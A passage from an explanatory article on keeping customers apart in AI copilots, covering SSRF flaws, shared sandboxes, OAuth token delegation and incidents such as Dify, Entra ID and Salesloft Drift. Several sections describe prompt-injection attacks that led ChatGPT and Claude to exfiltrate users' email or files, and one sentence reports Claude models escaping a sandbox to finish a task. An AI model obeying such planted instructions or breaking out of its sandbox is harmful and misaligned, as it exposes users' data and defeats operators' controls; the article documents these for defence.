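Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but didn't finish the redesign that eliminated the key until July 2026. Microsoft reviewed its access logs, found no unauthorized activity apart from the researchers' testing, and said no customer data was accessed.

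CosmosEscape is a problem for anyone who builds a copilot on a rented database, because the builder can't fix a flaw in the database service itself. The accounting company could put the right tenant condition in every query and still lose both Alder's and Birch's invoices to a stranger who rented a database from the same cloud. The company can only choose its supplier and limit how much it stores in the database.

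### The same flaw in 2025 and 2026

After Microsoft fixed the SSRF flaw in Copilot Studio, a similar one turned up in ChatGPT. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, disclosed it in November 2025. The builder of a custom GPT can define Actions, which contact outside services, and OpenAI didn't properly validate the addresses. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, Krut reached Azure's metadata service and could obtain a token for the identity that ChatGPT's servers used there. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* adds that the attack relied on a redirect and a header that the customer could set, nearly the same combination as in Copilot Studio. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly. SecurityWeek reports that the token could have given access to OpenAI's underlying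 cloud infrastructure, but not that Krut used it to reach any user's data.

By default, LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, placed no restrictions on which services its agents could contact (GCVE, 2026).

Microsoft disclosed several more cases in 2026. One affected its Azure MCP Server, which connects AI agents to Azure (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26118*, 2026). Another affected Azure OpenAI, which hosts OpenAI's models for businesses, and scored 9.9 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45499* (2026). An August case in Microsoft Copilot in Azure, an assistant for managing cloud resources, scored 7.7 in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69855* (2026). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) covers a critical October case in the Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that helps keep cloud systems running.

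The entries for Azure OpenAI and Copilot in Azure both specify an "authorized attacker", meaning someone with some legitimate access, such as a paying customer. Neither entry identifies whose data that attacker could have reached. Judging only from the scores, the effects seem to have gone beyond the faulty component, as one would expect if a forged request reached an internal service.

In August, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were exploiting SSRF in MLflow, a widely used platform for managing machine learning projects, to steal credentials. SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also depended on a request flaw in Bing, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

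In May 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. If so, teams that share no code should all make the same mistake. By October, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed it after Mohiuddin's reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Five US federal servers still had open findings.

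That is decent support for the argument, but five fixes don't show how common the flaw is unless we know how many servers Mohiuddin examined. The growing number of reports also partly reflects more AI products and more people searching them for flaws. The cases do establish that experienced teams still make an error that Microsoft had to fix publicly in 2024.

MCP servers also widen the set of possible attackers. In Copilot Studio, a customer with an account typed the address into a settings page. An MCP server may instead take the address from the agent, so an outsider who can plant text in something the agent reads might be able to choose it. But many organisations run MCP servers only for themselves, so a forged request exposes their own internal systems. Other customers are at risk only if a provider runs the server for many of them.

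### Controlling outbound requests

The simplest fix is to reject redirects, which worked for Health Bot's data connections. But some legitimate services redirect, and a product that supports them must check each new address before following it. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases, sanitized the values users entered but failed to control redirects, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*.

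Checking a site's domain name is also not enough. Software looks up the name's numeric address each time it connects, and the name's owner controls the result. The owner can supply a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later, which is called DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the server has to connect to the same address it checked. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix includes a guard against rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

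A feature that needs only a few known destinations can be limited to a fixed list. Weaviate, for example, restricted its Google module to Google's own servers. However, the list has to cover every function that makes requests. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content, and one checked the domain against a list while the other fetched any address it received. Sending all outbound requests through one component avoids this problem, because developers write and repair the check in one place. That component should be outside any environment that customers can control, or a customer could disable it, as happened to the firewall rules in ChaosDB.

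A copilot platform that lets customers connect their own services can't limit requests to a short list of approved destinations. It can still send those requests from machines that have no managed identity and no route to the provider's internal network. If Alder's administrator then enters an internal address, the request fails even if the address check wrongly allows it.

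## What goes wrong when customers share a sandbox, session or plugin service?

Many copilots also run code for their customers. Suppose Alder's bookkeeper uploads 600 fuel receipts and asks for a chart of spending by van. A short program can add up the figures more cheaply and reliably than a language model, so the model writes one and the orchestrator runs it on the accounting company's machines. Plugins also bring in code. A plugin might connect the copilot to a chat service, and on some platforms customers write and install their own.

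Nobody at the accounting company reads this code before it runs. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who rent the cloud company's sandboxes, warns that untrusted code can come from a model, a user or a dependency (ready-made code that a program downloads and uses). So an honest bookkeeper can end up running a stranger's code. The model may also probe the sandbox's limits without being asked to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox because it helped them finish a task.

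### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own memory, but processes can still open the same files and use the same network unless rules prevent it. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and running programs. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape one container and reach the others. Some providers add gVisor, a program that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself.

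Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. Small virtual machines leave out most of the simulated devices that ordinary ones have, so they start quickly and need little memory.

| Boundary | What it separates | What stays shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory, plus files and network if someone adds rules | The kernel | Very little delay |
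| Container | Files, network and the list of running programs | The kernel, unless a layer such as gVisor stands in between | A short start-up |
| Small virtual machine | All of these, and the kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor | Starting another operating system, and memory for it |

Anthropic uses all three kinds of boundary, though its virtual machine is full-sized rather than small. Only its chat site, claude.ai, has to keep customers apart on shared machines. Each session there runs in a gVisor container that lasts no longer than the session. The company found that established parts, such as gVisor and the hypervisor, were dependable, but a network proxy it had written itself failed.

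Other companies had similar experiences in 2026. In cases where the mechanism is public, researchers reached someone else's data without having to break out of a container or virtual machine. This doesn't prove that those boundaries are secure, since people who can break a hypervisor may prefer not to publish.

### Two customers inside one sandbox

A sandbox can isolate code from the rest of the system without protecting the customers who share it from each other. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, every process has the powers of root, the unrestricted Linux account, so giving each customer a separate Linux user doesn't keep them apart. If Alder's code and Birch's code ran in one sandbox, each could read the other's files and connect to the other's programs. Cloudflare calls the sandbox "the smallest unit of trust" and recommends one for each user or each job.

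Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants, shared more than this advice allows. Developers could add Python code to a chatbot, which Google calls an agent. Google Cloud customers group their resources into projects. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), all agents that used this feature in the same project ran their code in one environment, which Google managed.

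Code from any agent could overwrite the shared environment's system files, including the program that ran every agent's code. Someone with permission to edit one agent could read the conversations of the project's other agents and make those agents display false messages, such as a request for a password. An administrator could restrict the edit permission to a single agent, but the restriction had no effect inside the environment. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack didn't touch the model.

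The flaw crossed between agents in the same project but not between Google's customers, and Varonis tested it only in its own environment. The "customers" in the title of Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) are the people who chat with a company's bot. The flaw would have been worse for an agency that built bots for several clients in one project, because those clients are in effect tenants.

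Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw, but one could have gone unnoticed because the customer's logs didn't record the overwriting.

### Rovo's neighbours

The most alarming claim made about shared sessions in 2026 has the least evidence. A session is the state a server keeps for one user's ongoing work. On September 24, a Reddit user posted that an isolation failure had exposed Rovo sessions belonging to other users and tenants, and linked to a write-up called *So apparently Rovo has neighbors*. According to the post, which OffSeq reproduces, someone had found these sessions, reached them and run code in their owners' contexts. The user attributed the exposure to "simple isolation misconfigurations".

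If this is right, the intruder could probably see whatever each session's owner could see, despite Atlassian's promise that Rovo's agents follow the user's permissions.

The account comes from one researcher, whose post doesn't specify the misconfiguration, what data the sessions held, or whether the other tenants were real customers or accounts the researcher had set up for the test. The post gives the severity as critical but doesn't say who rated it. If Atlassian did, that would mean the company had accepted the report. The longer analysis on OffSeq's page is machine-generated from the post, so it isn't independent confirmation. The page had no details of a patch when OffSeq last updated it, a few hours after the post. RovoBlast, the crafted-link flaw that Mascellino (2026) covered in August in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, is a separate problem.

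The word "neighbors" suggests that the sessions could reach each other over a network, as a customer's copilot in Copilot Studio could reach nearby machines. But users could also get into each other's sessions if a server accepted a session identifier from anyone.

Cloudflare warns developers about this second error. In its system, a name determines which sandbox and saved files a request can reach, but it doesn't show who sent the request. The server should derive the name from the authenticated user and not take it from the web address, just as it shouldn't trust a tenant_id from a client that may have been tampered with.

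### Dify

Similar errors in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, are much better documented. Companies can install Dify on their own machines or use its makers' cloud service, which anyone can join and where many tenants share one system. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes four flaws that the security company Zafran found, three of which had effects across tenants on the cloud service.

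| Flaw | What Dify failed to check | What an attacker could get | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing settings | Whether the application belonged to the tenant changing its settings | Messages and replies sent after the change | Other tenants' |
| Plugin service | Whether text from a user altered the address of an internal request | Mainly performance data | Potentially other tenants' |
| Document preview | Whether the user was allowed to open the document | The first 3,000 characters | Other tenants' |
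| File attachments | Whether the file already belonged to someone else's message | The contents, if the chatbot could read files | Other users' in the same tenant |

Tracing means recording what an application does so developers can find faults and measure costs. Dify sends these records, which include the full text of conversations, to a monitoring service that the developer chooses. The server accepted new tracing settings for any application without checking who owned it. An attacker could identify the application to target because Dify gave its identifier to everyone who used it. The attacker could therefore have received another company's conversations for as long as the new setting stayed in place.

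The plugin service ran plugins for all tenants and distinguished them by an identifier in the address of each internal request. Another component filled in the identifier, but it also copied text from users into the address without checking it, so a user could direct a request outside their own tenant's area. Zafran scored this flaw 9.4 out of 10, above the tracing flaw's 9.1, although few of the service's functions were reachable this way. Shani and Zaban argue that any function Dify's developers add or change later could turn it into a serious leak. That is a good reason to repair the design, but the tracing flaw was more urgent for customers because it exposed whole conversations.

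Published reports disagree about whether these attacks required a login. Zafran's summary states that conversations could be read "without authentication", but its technical explanation states that an attacker needed a Dify account, as does OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws. The difference hardly matters on the cloud service, where anyone can sign up, but on a company's private installation an outsider would first have to obtain an account. For the plugin service, Shani and Zaban found that one route needed no login, while OSV's *CVE-2026-41948* (2026) refers to authenticated users.

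Zafran made its first report in December 2025. Dify released a partial fix in May 2026 and a full one, version 1.15.0, in June. Shani and Zaban do not describe any real attacks.

They also found that Dify had been opening customers' PDFs with a component that had a publicly known flaw for 18 months. They believe a malicious PDF could have given an attacker access to the system. They recommend running file-reading software in a sandbox, so a copilot may need one even if it never runs customers' code.

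### Checking who owns the object

An attacker needed the file's identifier to exploit the preview or attachment flaw. Dify's identifiers are UUIDs, a common type. A fully random UUID has 122 random bits, or about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. If a service stored a million files and an attacker tried a billion identifiers a second, finding the first file would take about 170 trillion years on average. Guessing is impractical, but identifiers leak through browser histories and other flaws, and some, like Dify's application identifier, were never secret.

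The remedy is an ownership check on every request, in which the server compares the object's owner with the person asking. When someone requests a preview, the server takes the user and tenant from the signed token and looks for a document with both the requested identifier and that tenant. If a Birch user sends the identifier of Alder's timber contract, the search finds nothing, and the user gets the same reply as for a document that doesn't exist.

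The server must then check whether this user may open the document. Dify's attachment function checked the tenant but not the user, so Alder's warehouse clerk, with the right identifier, could have used a chatbot as a confused deputy by asking it to read out a payroll file the clerk had no right to open.

These checks take almost no computing time but require development work, because every function that accepts an identifier needs them and one omission is enough for a leak. Dify's ordinary file links carried a cryptographic signature and expired after five minutes by default, but its preview function accepted the bare identifier, which bypassed both protections.

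### Separate sandboxes with a shared package store

Separate sandboxes don't keep customers apart if all the sandboxes can write to the same place. ChatGPT runs code in containers that OpenAI had blocked from the internet and from other accounts' containers. The code still needed dependencies, so OpenAI let the containers download them from an internal package store. On September 8, 2026, the security company Check Point reported that a container could also attach data to an item in the store, and that another account's container could read that data.

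Check Point called the result a "shared clipboard". *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) traces it to credentials that let the containers change information about stored items as well as fetch packages. Read-only credentials would have prevented this, probably without any downside for users.

The clipboard could expose a victim's email only if something in the victim's session put the data there. The researchers did this with a prompt injection hidden in a shared conversation or a custom GPT. In their demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally, but it also searched the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result where the attacker's session could collect it. The only sign was a label mentioning Gmail, which appeared after the search. Ofonagoro described this flaw as the hijacking of a session, though the attack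 also required deceiving the model and exposed only what the victim's session could reach.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes only a demonstration by Check Point, although its title suggests real thefts. OpenAI has shut down the package store involved. An earlier report, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, described another way for data to leave ChatGPT's code environment.

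Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work. A proxy let Cowork's virtual machine contact only approved destinations, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file, together with an attacker's access key, could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked each request's destination but not whose key it carried. It now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. As with the package store, approving the destination gave the sandbox access to more functions than it needed.

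### What separation costs

Giving each user a sandbox takes a lot of memory. If 2,000 of the accounting company's users are working at once and each sandbox reserves half a gigabyte, the company needs 1,000 gigabytes, most of it idle while people read their answers. If the company instead creates a sandbox for each job, and only one user in 20 is running code at any moment, it needs 50 gigabytes in total, but every job has to wait for a new sandbox to start.

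A sandbox per job is also safer for the user, because code from a bad dependency can't stay there and read tomorrow's payroll file. But if the bookkeeper asks a second question about the fuel receipts, the orchestrator has to load them again. A sandbox per session, as on claude.ai, seems a reasonable compromise for most copilots, though Anthropic acknowledges that the lack of a lasting workspace limits what Claude can do on claude.ai.

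Deleting the sandbox after use would also have limited the damage in Dialogflow CX, because it would have removed the attacker's changes. However, this works only if the next sandbox starts clean. Cloudflare lets developers save a sandbox's files, including any access tokens among them, as a snapshot and restore them later. If a developer reuses one customer's snapshot for another, the second customer gets the first one's files.

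Disposal can also destroy evidence unless the provider first copies the logs elsewhere. Strong boundaries can block monitoring as well. When companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the boundary around Claude also kept that software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

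Blocking network connections between sandboxes is easy, because Alder's code shouldn't need to connect to Birch's. Keeping credentials out of the sandboxes takes more work. Varonis obtained access tokens for a Google account from inside Dialogflow CX's shared environment, and the harm was small only because that account had narrow permissions. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained much broader access in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, a service for running AI agents. The default permissions were too broad, so a compromised agent gave the team privileged access to data in a customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects.

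Cloudflare recommends that code in the sandbox send its requests without a credential, and that a component outside the sandbox add it. The code then can't copy the credential, but while it is running it can still make requests that use the credential's permissions. The developer therefore has to limit which requests the component will forward. If the component accepts any invoice query and uses a database credential that covers every tenant, Alder's code could obtain Birch's invoices without escaping the sandbox.

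## Whose permissions does a shared service use when it fetches data?

The provider has to decide whose credential to use, whether it sits inside or outside the sandbox. Suppose the accounting company puts its invoices table behind an invoice service, a program that queries the database and returns rows. When Alder's bookkeeper asks about overdue invoices, the orchestrator calls this service. The orchestrator can make the call under its own service credential, the bookkeeper's identity, or the agent's identity, where an agent is a copilot set up to carry out tasks with some independence.

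### One request, three identities

With a service credential, the orchestrator checks the bookkeeper's token, then uses its own key to request Alder's overdue invoices from the invoice service. The invoice service can verify that the orchestrator sent the request, but not that it was made on Alder's behalf. The tenant is a value in the request, and if a bug or a prompt injection changes it to "birch", the invoice service returns Birch's rows. The managed identity that Tenable reached through Copilot Studio was a credential of this type.

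With delegated access, the orchestrator sends a token that identifies both the bookkeeper and Alder. The invoice service takes the tenant from the token, so a request for Birch's rows fails regardless of what the model wrote in the request. A tricked orchestrator can still leak anything the bookkeeper is allowed to read. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server in which an outsider's support ticket contained instructions that ran with an internal user's privileges.

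An agent identity suits work that happens when nobody is signed in. Alder's administrator might set up an agent that reminds customers about late payments every Monday at 6 a.m. The agent has its own account in Alder's tenant, with permission to read invoices and send reminders. The invoice service can verify which agent is calling, but not who asked it to. Birch's rows are safe, but Alder's warehouse clerk could use the agent to learn about invoices that the clerk isn't allowed to open.

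| Identity in the request | What the invoice service can verify | Leak if the caller is tricked | Leak if someone steals the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credential | The orchestrator is calling | Every tenant's invoices | Every tenant's invoices, until the company replaces the key |
| Delegated access | The orchestrator is calling for Alder's bookkeeper | What the bookkeeper may read | The same, until the token expires |
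| Agent identity | Alder's reminder agent is calling | What the agent may read at Alder | The same, until someone revokes the credential |

The last row assumes a separate account for each tenant. If the accounting company gives its reminder agent one account for all customers, that account is in effect a service credential. The middle row assumes that an attacker steals only one token. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can collect the token of every user who asks a question while the attacker controls it.

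Service credentials are still common because they are simple, and some jobs, such as backups, don't belong to any user. They become a problem when a program uses them to answer a particular person's question.

Hardy's 1988 paper, which named this problem, also describes ways to fix it. Tymshare's staff first let the compiler "switch hats", choosing for each file whether to use its own authority or the user's. Hardy found this unsatisfactory because some programs soon needed to choose among more than two authorities. The paper recommends capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would have had no reason to open the billing file under its own authority.

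Delegated access lets a service switch whose permission it uses. The token carries the bookkeeper's permission, but the request still names the invoices separately, so an orchestrator that holds several tokens has to attach the right one. Ordinary code should choose the token so that a prompt injection can't affect the choice.

### What a token contains

Many of these systems use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to data held by another without sharing a password. An authorization server issues an access token, and the program sends it with each request. The token is often a list of fields with a cryptographic signature, which shows that the issuer wrote the fields and nobody has changed them since.

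| Field | Value for the bookkeeper's request | What can happen if the invoice service ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The accounting company's identity provider | An attacker presents a token from their own server |
| Subject | The bookkeeper | A clerk reads what only the bookkeeper may see |
| Tenant | Alder | A user at one customer reads another's rows |
| Intended recipient, or audience | The invoice service | A token meant for a different service works here |
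| Scope | Read invoices | A program with permission to read also makes changes |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | A stolen token works indefinitely |

According to Microsoft's *Get access on behalf of a user*, tokens for Microsoft Graph show whether the app is acting for a signed-in user or under its own identity. An app may be allowed to do both, and the data it can access may be very different in each case.

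A request can carry a validly signed token and still be illegitimate. Birch's manager also has a properly signed token, so the invoice service has to compare the token's tenant field with the requested rows. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it without further proof.

### How token exchange works

When the bookkeeper signs in, the browser gets a token whose intended recipient is the orchestrator. The invoice service should reject that token, because it isn't the intended recipient. The orchestrator therefore has to trade it for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 8693. At the accounting company it would go as follows:

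1. The orchestrator checks the bookkeeper's token.
2. It sends the token to the authorization server with its own credential, and specifies the service and scope it wants.
3. The authorization server decides whether this orchestrator may act for this user at that service.
4. If so, it issues a new token. The subject is still the bookkeeper, but the recipient is now the invoice service and the scope covers only reading invoices.
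5. The invoice service checks the new token and returns Alder's rows.

The standard doesn't require the orchestrator to present its own credential in step 2, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

The new token can support what the standard calls impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the bookkeeper, so the invoice service can't distinguish the orchestrator from the bookkeeper. With delegation, the token identifies both, so the logs can show that the orchestrator made the request for the bookkeeper. Delegation is better for a copilot because an investigator will want to know whether a person or a program read 4,000 invoices in a minute.

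A token's scopes apply at every service it covers. If the orchestrator asks for one token to read and write at both the invoice service and the payroll service, the token allows all four combinations, including changes to payroll. Using a separate token for each service avoids this. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, so if Alder dismisses the bookkeeper at noon, a token issued at 11:59 may keep working until it expires. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

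Security Copilot uses Microsoft's version, the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft says the flow passes on only permissions delegated by the user, never roles assigned to the application. If it passed on the application's roles, a user could gain access through the application that they don't have themselves.

### Why the Model Context Protocol forbids forwarding a token

A developer could skip the exchange by having the orchestrator forward the bookkeeper's original token and configuring the invoice service to accept it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this for its servers. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens meant for that server and never to pass on a token it has received. To get data from another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. The rule applies to a lot of software, since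 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives reasons not to forward tokens. Forwarding works only if several services accept the same token, so an attacker who compromises one can use the tokens it receives at all the others. Forwarding also makes logs unreliable, because the last service in the chain may record a request as coming from someone other than the server that sent it. A client might also use the token to call that service directly, bypassing any request limits or checks in between.

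The ban on forwarding tokens doesn't specify whose permissions the separate token carries. An MCP server could reject every token not issued for it, fetch invoices with one service credential for all tenants, and still comply. The tenant boundary would then again depend on a value in the request. The November 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), also made authorization optional.

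MCP servers can also be confused deputies when they connect AI applications to an outside service, such as a bank. Some identify themselves to the service by the same name whichever application is calling. If the bookkeeper has approved that name before, the bank may not ask for approval again, even if the request now comes from an attacker's application. The specification therefore requires such servers to get the user's approval for each application separately.

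### The Entra ID flaw

A system can sign its tokens properly and still fail to compare a token's tenant with the tenant being accessed. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, signs users in to services such as Exchange Online (email) and SharePoint Online (files). Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes an Entra ID flaw, CVE-2025-55241, that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's tenant.

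Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials, known as actor tokens, to call one another. Exchange, for example, could get an actor token signed by Entra ID and wrap it in another token that specified the user it was acting for. Because the outer token was unsigned, anyone holding an actor token could act as any user in the tenant when calling a given service for 24 hours. Nobody could revoke the actor token in that time, customers' access policies didn't apply to it, and Entra ID didn't record issuing it.

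That design was already weak inside one tenant. The Azure AD Graph, an older interface to customers' directories of users and settings, also didn't check whether the signed token and its unsigned wrapper specified the same tenant. Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, could therefore use an actor token from one test tenant to act as users in another, including its most powerful administrator. An attacker also needed the target's tenant identifier, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft assigned those numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess them.

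An administrator at that level can get access to all of the tenant's email and files, which Microsoft 365 Copilot also searches. Copilot was not involved in the flaw, but it relies on the same identity service to keep tenants separate.

Mollema tried the individual steps only in test tenants and opened no customer's data. The claim about nearly every tenant is therefore an inference, but it is a strong one because all customers used the same interface. Mollema couldn't test Microsoft's separate national clouds because they were inaccessible to him. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) records the maximum severity score of 10.

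Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain actor tokens for that interface. According to Mollema, Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers could do little to check this themselves, because an attacker could read their directory without leaving a trace in their logs. But changes to the directory usually left an odd log entry that paired the administrator's username with Exchange's display name.

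Comparing the two tenant fields fixed the flaw. Token exchange would also have addressed the underlying design weakness, because the authorization server would have had to approve and sign each use of a person's identity. With actor tokens, Exchange could insert any user's identity without that approval.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, which belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their client records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how thieves used stolen tokens in August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

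Between March and June, the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that the thieves then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and obtained Drift customers' tokens. They didn't have to trick the chatbot. The Salesforce thefts ran from at least August 8 to August 18. Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to harvest more credentials, because the thieves searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services.

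Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, The Hacker News reported. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, while others may not have disclosed a theft or finished investigating. Even counting only the 22, this is a confirmed theft from many customers of one AI product, which is more than anyone has shown for the Entra ID flaw.

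Salesforce's software wasn't at fault, according to Google. It received valid tokens and returned the data they covered. The limits on the tokens seem to have worked in at least one case. On August 9 the thieves used another Drift connection to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but they could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

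Each token was limited, but the thieves had many of them. Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, said in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that a single stolen token let the thieves "access tokens for any Drift linked organization". Delegated access protects tenants from each other when a program is tricked, but it protects them much less when the program stores every tenant's tokens in one place, because a thief who gets into the store can reach as much data as with a service credential for all of them.

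A chatbot that works at night can't ask the customer to sign in each time, so it has to store a credential, usually a refresh token, which lasts longer than an access token and can be exchanged for new ones. The accounting company could encrypt each tenant's refresh tokens under a separate key and let only one small component use them. It could also choose tokens that work only with proof of a matching secret key, so that copying a token isn't enough to use it. It isn't clear which of these measures would have stopped the Drift thieves. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how they got into the Amazon environment or why the tokens were there.

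Customers also lost time. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect the two products, but its alert didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers learned of the theft from Google on August 26, and until then any passwords in the exported records could still have been working. Unlike with Entra ID, customers could at least investigate, because the logs survived even though the thieves deleted their query jobs.

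### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025 so that customers could reach their Asana data from AI assistants. On June 4 it found a bug in the server that, with no attacker involved, could have shown one organisation's data to users at another.

Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed "certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the MCP server, within the limits of a user's permissions (UpGuard, 2025). This seems to mean the permissions of the person whose data leaked, because Asana offered each customer a list of its own MCP users whose data others might have read. If so, the bug could not have exposed data from an organisation where nobody used the server. On June 16, Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have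 exposed your data* lists project details, discussions and uploaded files among the material that could have leaked.

There is no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to check the data they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently thought some might have received other customers' data. An honest user could easily miss another organisation's task in an assistant's summary.

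Asana took the server offline until June 17. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that the company also reset every connection, so users had to reconnect manually. Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, according to Lyons in The Register. The server may have queried under its own credential with a filter missing, or it may have attached one user's identity to another user's request. Delegated access would have prevented a leak caused by a missing filter, but not one caused by an identity mix-up, because the database would have received a valid request under the wrong user's identity.

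The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance addresses one form of that mix-up, in which a server resumes one user's saved work for another. It recommends the same remedy as for Dify's files, which is to check that the user in the verified token owns the saved work.

### The user's permissions or the agent's?

Atlassian promises that Rovo follows the permissions of the user, never those of the agent's creator. Suppose a director at Alder builds an agent to answer questions about company policy and shares it with all staff. If the agent used the director's permissions, the clerk could ask it about payroll and get an answer. Under the rule Cross describes, the agent can find only what the clerk could already open.

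Some customers want agents that work alone to have their own accounts instead of a user's permissions. Vecchiato (2026), in *Team'26 Recap Serie*, lists "Agent Accounts" among the controls that Atlassian presented at its 2026 conference. These accounts give agents their own identities, which makes the agents' actions easier to audit. An administrator named Josh replied that they were critical for the company's full-scale use of agents. Josh argued that passing on all of a user's permissions to something that could run autonomously was risky in large and complex organisations, and that companies already give ordinary integrations separate accounts with carefully limited access.

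This is one forum comment, so it doesn't show how many administrators agree, but the argument is good. The bookkeeper may have picked up access to hundreds of folders over ten years, and an agent that sends payment reminders needs none of them. Josh also wrote that a person's account has a blast radius "so much smaller than a machine account". Josh presumably meant that a person does less damage than software with the same permissions, because people work slowly and get tired, though taken literally the remark is an argument against machine accounts.

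Atlassian could reply that an agent account brings back the confused deputy problem. If the account can read payroll data, anyone allowed to talk to the agent can try to get that data out of it. Josh could answer that an administrator shouldn't give the account access to payroll data, and that a user's permissions don't help when the agent runs without a user, such as at six on a Monday morning.

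When a user is present, a provider can apply both limits and allow only what the user and the agent are each permitted to do. For example, suppose the bookkeeper can read invoices, contracts and payroll summaries, and the reminder agent can read invoices and send reminders. When the agent acts for the bookkeeper, it can only read invoices. When it acts for the clerk, who can read only delivery notes, it can read nothing. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the components for this, in which an agent with its own identity and assigned permissions acts for a signed-in user who has consented. Rovo could get much the same result by combining its user rule with the limits on agents' data and skills that Vecchiato lists. Gaire and colleagues also recommend tying authentication to identity and keeping scopes narrow.

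Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the user is harder between companies, because the receiving service has to recognise both identities. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different types of token. Until there is one, a service may recognise the user but ignore the agent's identity, and so give the agent all of the user's permissions.

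For unattended work, the provider can keep the bookkeeper's refresh token or give the agent its own narrow account in Alder's tenant. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request a refresh token for long-running tasks. But with that token, the agent keeps the bookkeeper's access all night, and the provider has another store of tokens to protect. The narrow account seems better for reminders, provided somebody also controls who sees the results. If the agent posts a list of late payers in a channel open to all staff, the clerk can read it without asking the agent anything.

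The invoice service still has to query the database, whichever identity it receives. If it uses a database role that bypasses the rules on individual rows, the bookkeeper's token no longer limits what the database returns.

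## How can a user get past the copilot's rules to the database?

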